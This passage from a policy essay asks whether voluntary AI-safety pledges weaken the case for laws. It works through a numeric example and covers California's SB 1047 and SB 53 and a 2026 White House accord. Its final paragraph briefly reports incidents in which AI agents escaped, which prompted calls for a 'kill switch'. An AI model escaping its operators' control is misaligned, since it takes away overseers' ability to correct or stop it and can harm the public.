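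But the experiments measured what people said they wanted. Whether a law passes also depends on lobbying, elections and other news, so the experiments don't show how much a drop in participants' support would lower its chances. In real disputes, companies' opponents also point out how little a programme demands.

Preemption is harmful only if the law was likely enough and the pledge weak enough. Suppose a law would prevent 40 units of harm and has a 50% chance of passing, so that it prevents 20 on average. A pledge prevents 10 units if no law passes. If the pledge lowers the chance of a law to 20%, the average becomes

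0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 16

and the public is worse off, even though the companies kept their word. If the chance falls only to 40%, the average is 22 and the pledge has helped. The two are equal when the chance of a law falls to one in three. A study that looked only at whether signers behaved better would call the pledge a success in either case.

Defenders of pledges reply that pledges can serve as drafts for later laws. Companies try out a rule and legislators see that it works, which makes it harder for opponents to claim that it is impossible. California's SB 53 fits this account well. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, sixteen companies promised in Seoul in May 2024 to write one, and in September 2025 California required the largest developers to have one and follow it. Legislators would have had trouble writing such a law without existing frameworks to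 show what it should contain.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before any of these pledges, so they did not produce the law. But they probably influenced how the code of practice tells developers to comply, since its safety chapter, like the pledges, relies on frameworks that companies write for themselves.

A pledge that serves as a draft for legislation can also limit the law that follows. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and allowed the state to sue over serious harm. Most of the leading developers had by then signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that mainly holds companies to documents they write themselves. This sequence is consistent with voluntary frameworks having made weaker rules look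 sufficient, but the pledges may have made little difference to the veto. Newsom's stated objection was that SB 1047 singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their use was, and the industry had lobbied hard against the bill.

At the federal level, the White House accord of September 2026 can hardly have caused President Trump's opposition to regulation, though it may make that opposition easier to defend. He had already signed an executive order aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety in 2025, as CBS News notes. The accord still resembles preemption in two ways. Trump has presented it as an alternative to regulation, and it covers most of the leading American developers, which is close to the full participation that had the strongest effect in Malhotra, Monin and Tomz's experiments.

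Years of pledges also did not prevent new demands for laws once the incidents became public. In September 2026 a bipartisan group of state attorneys general urged Congress to regulate large AI models, and Altman himself called for federal regulation. Around the time of the accord, Newsom signed two more bills on AI safeguards and an order that called for research into a "kill switch" for AI agents. People who had been content with promises may have changed their minds when the agents escaped, and an experiment about companies' good intentions could not capture that change.
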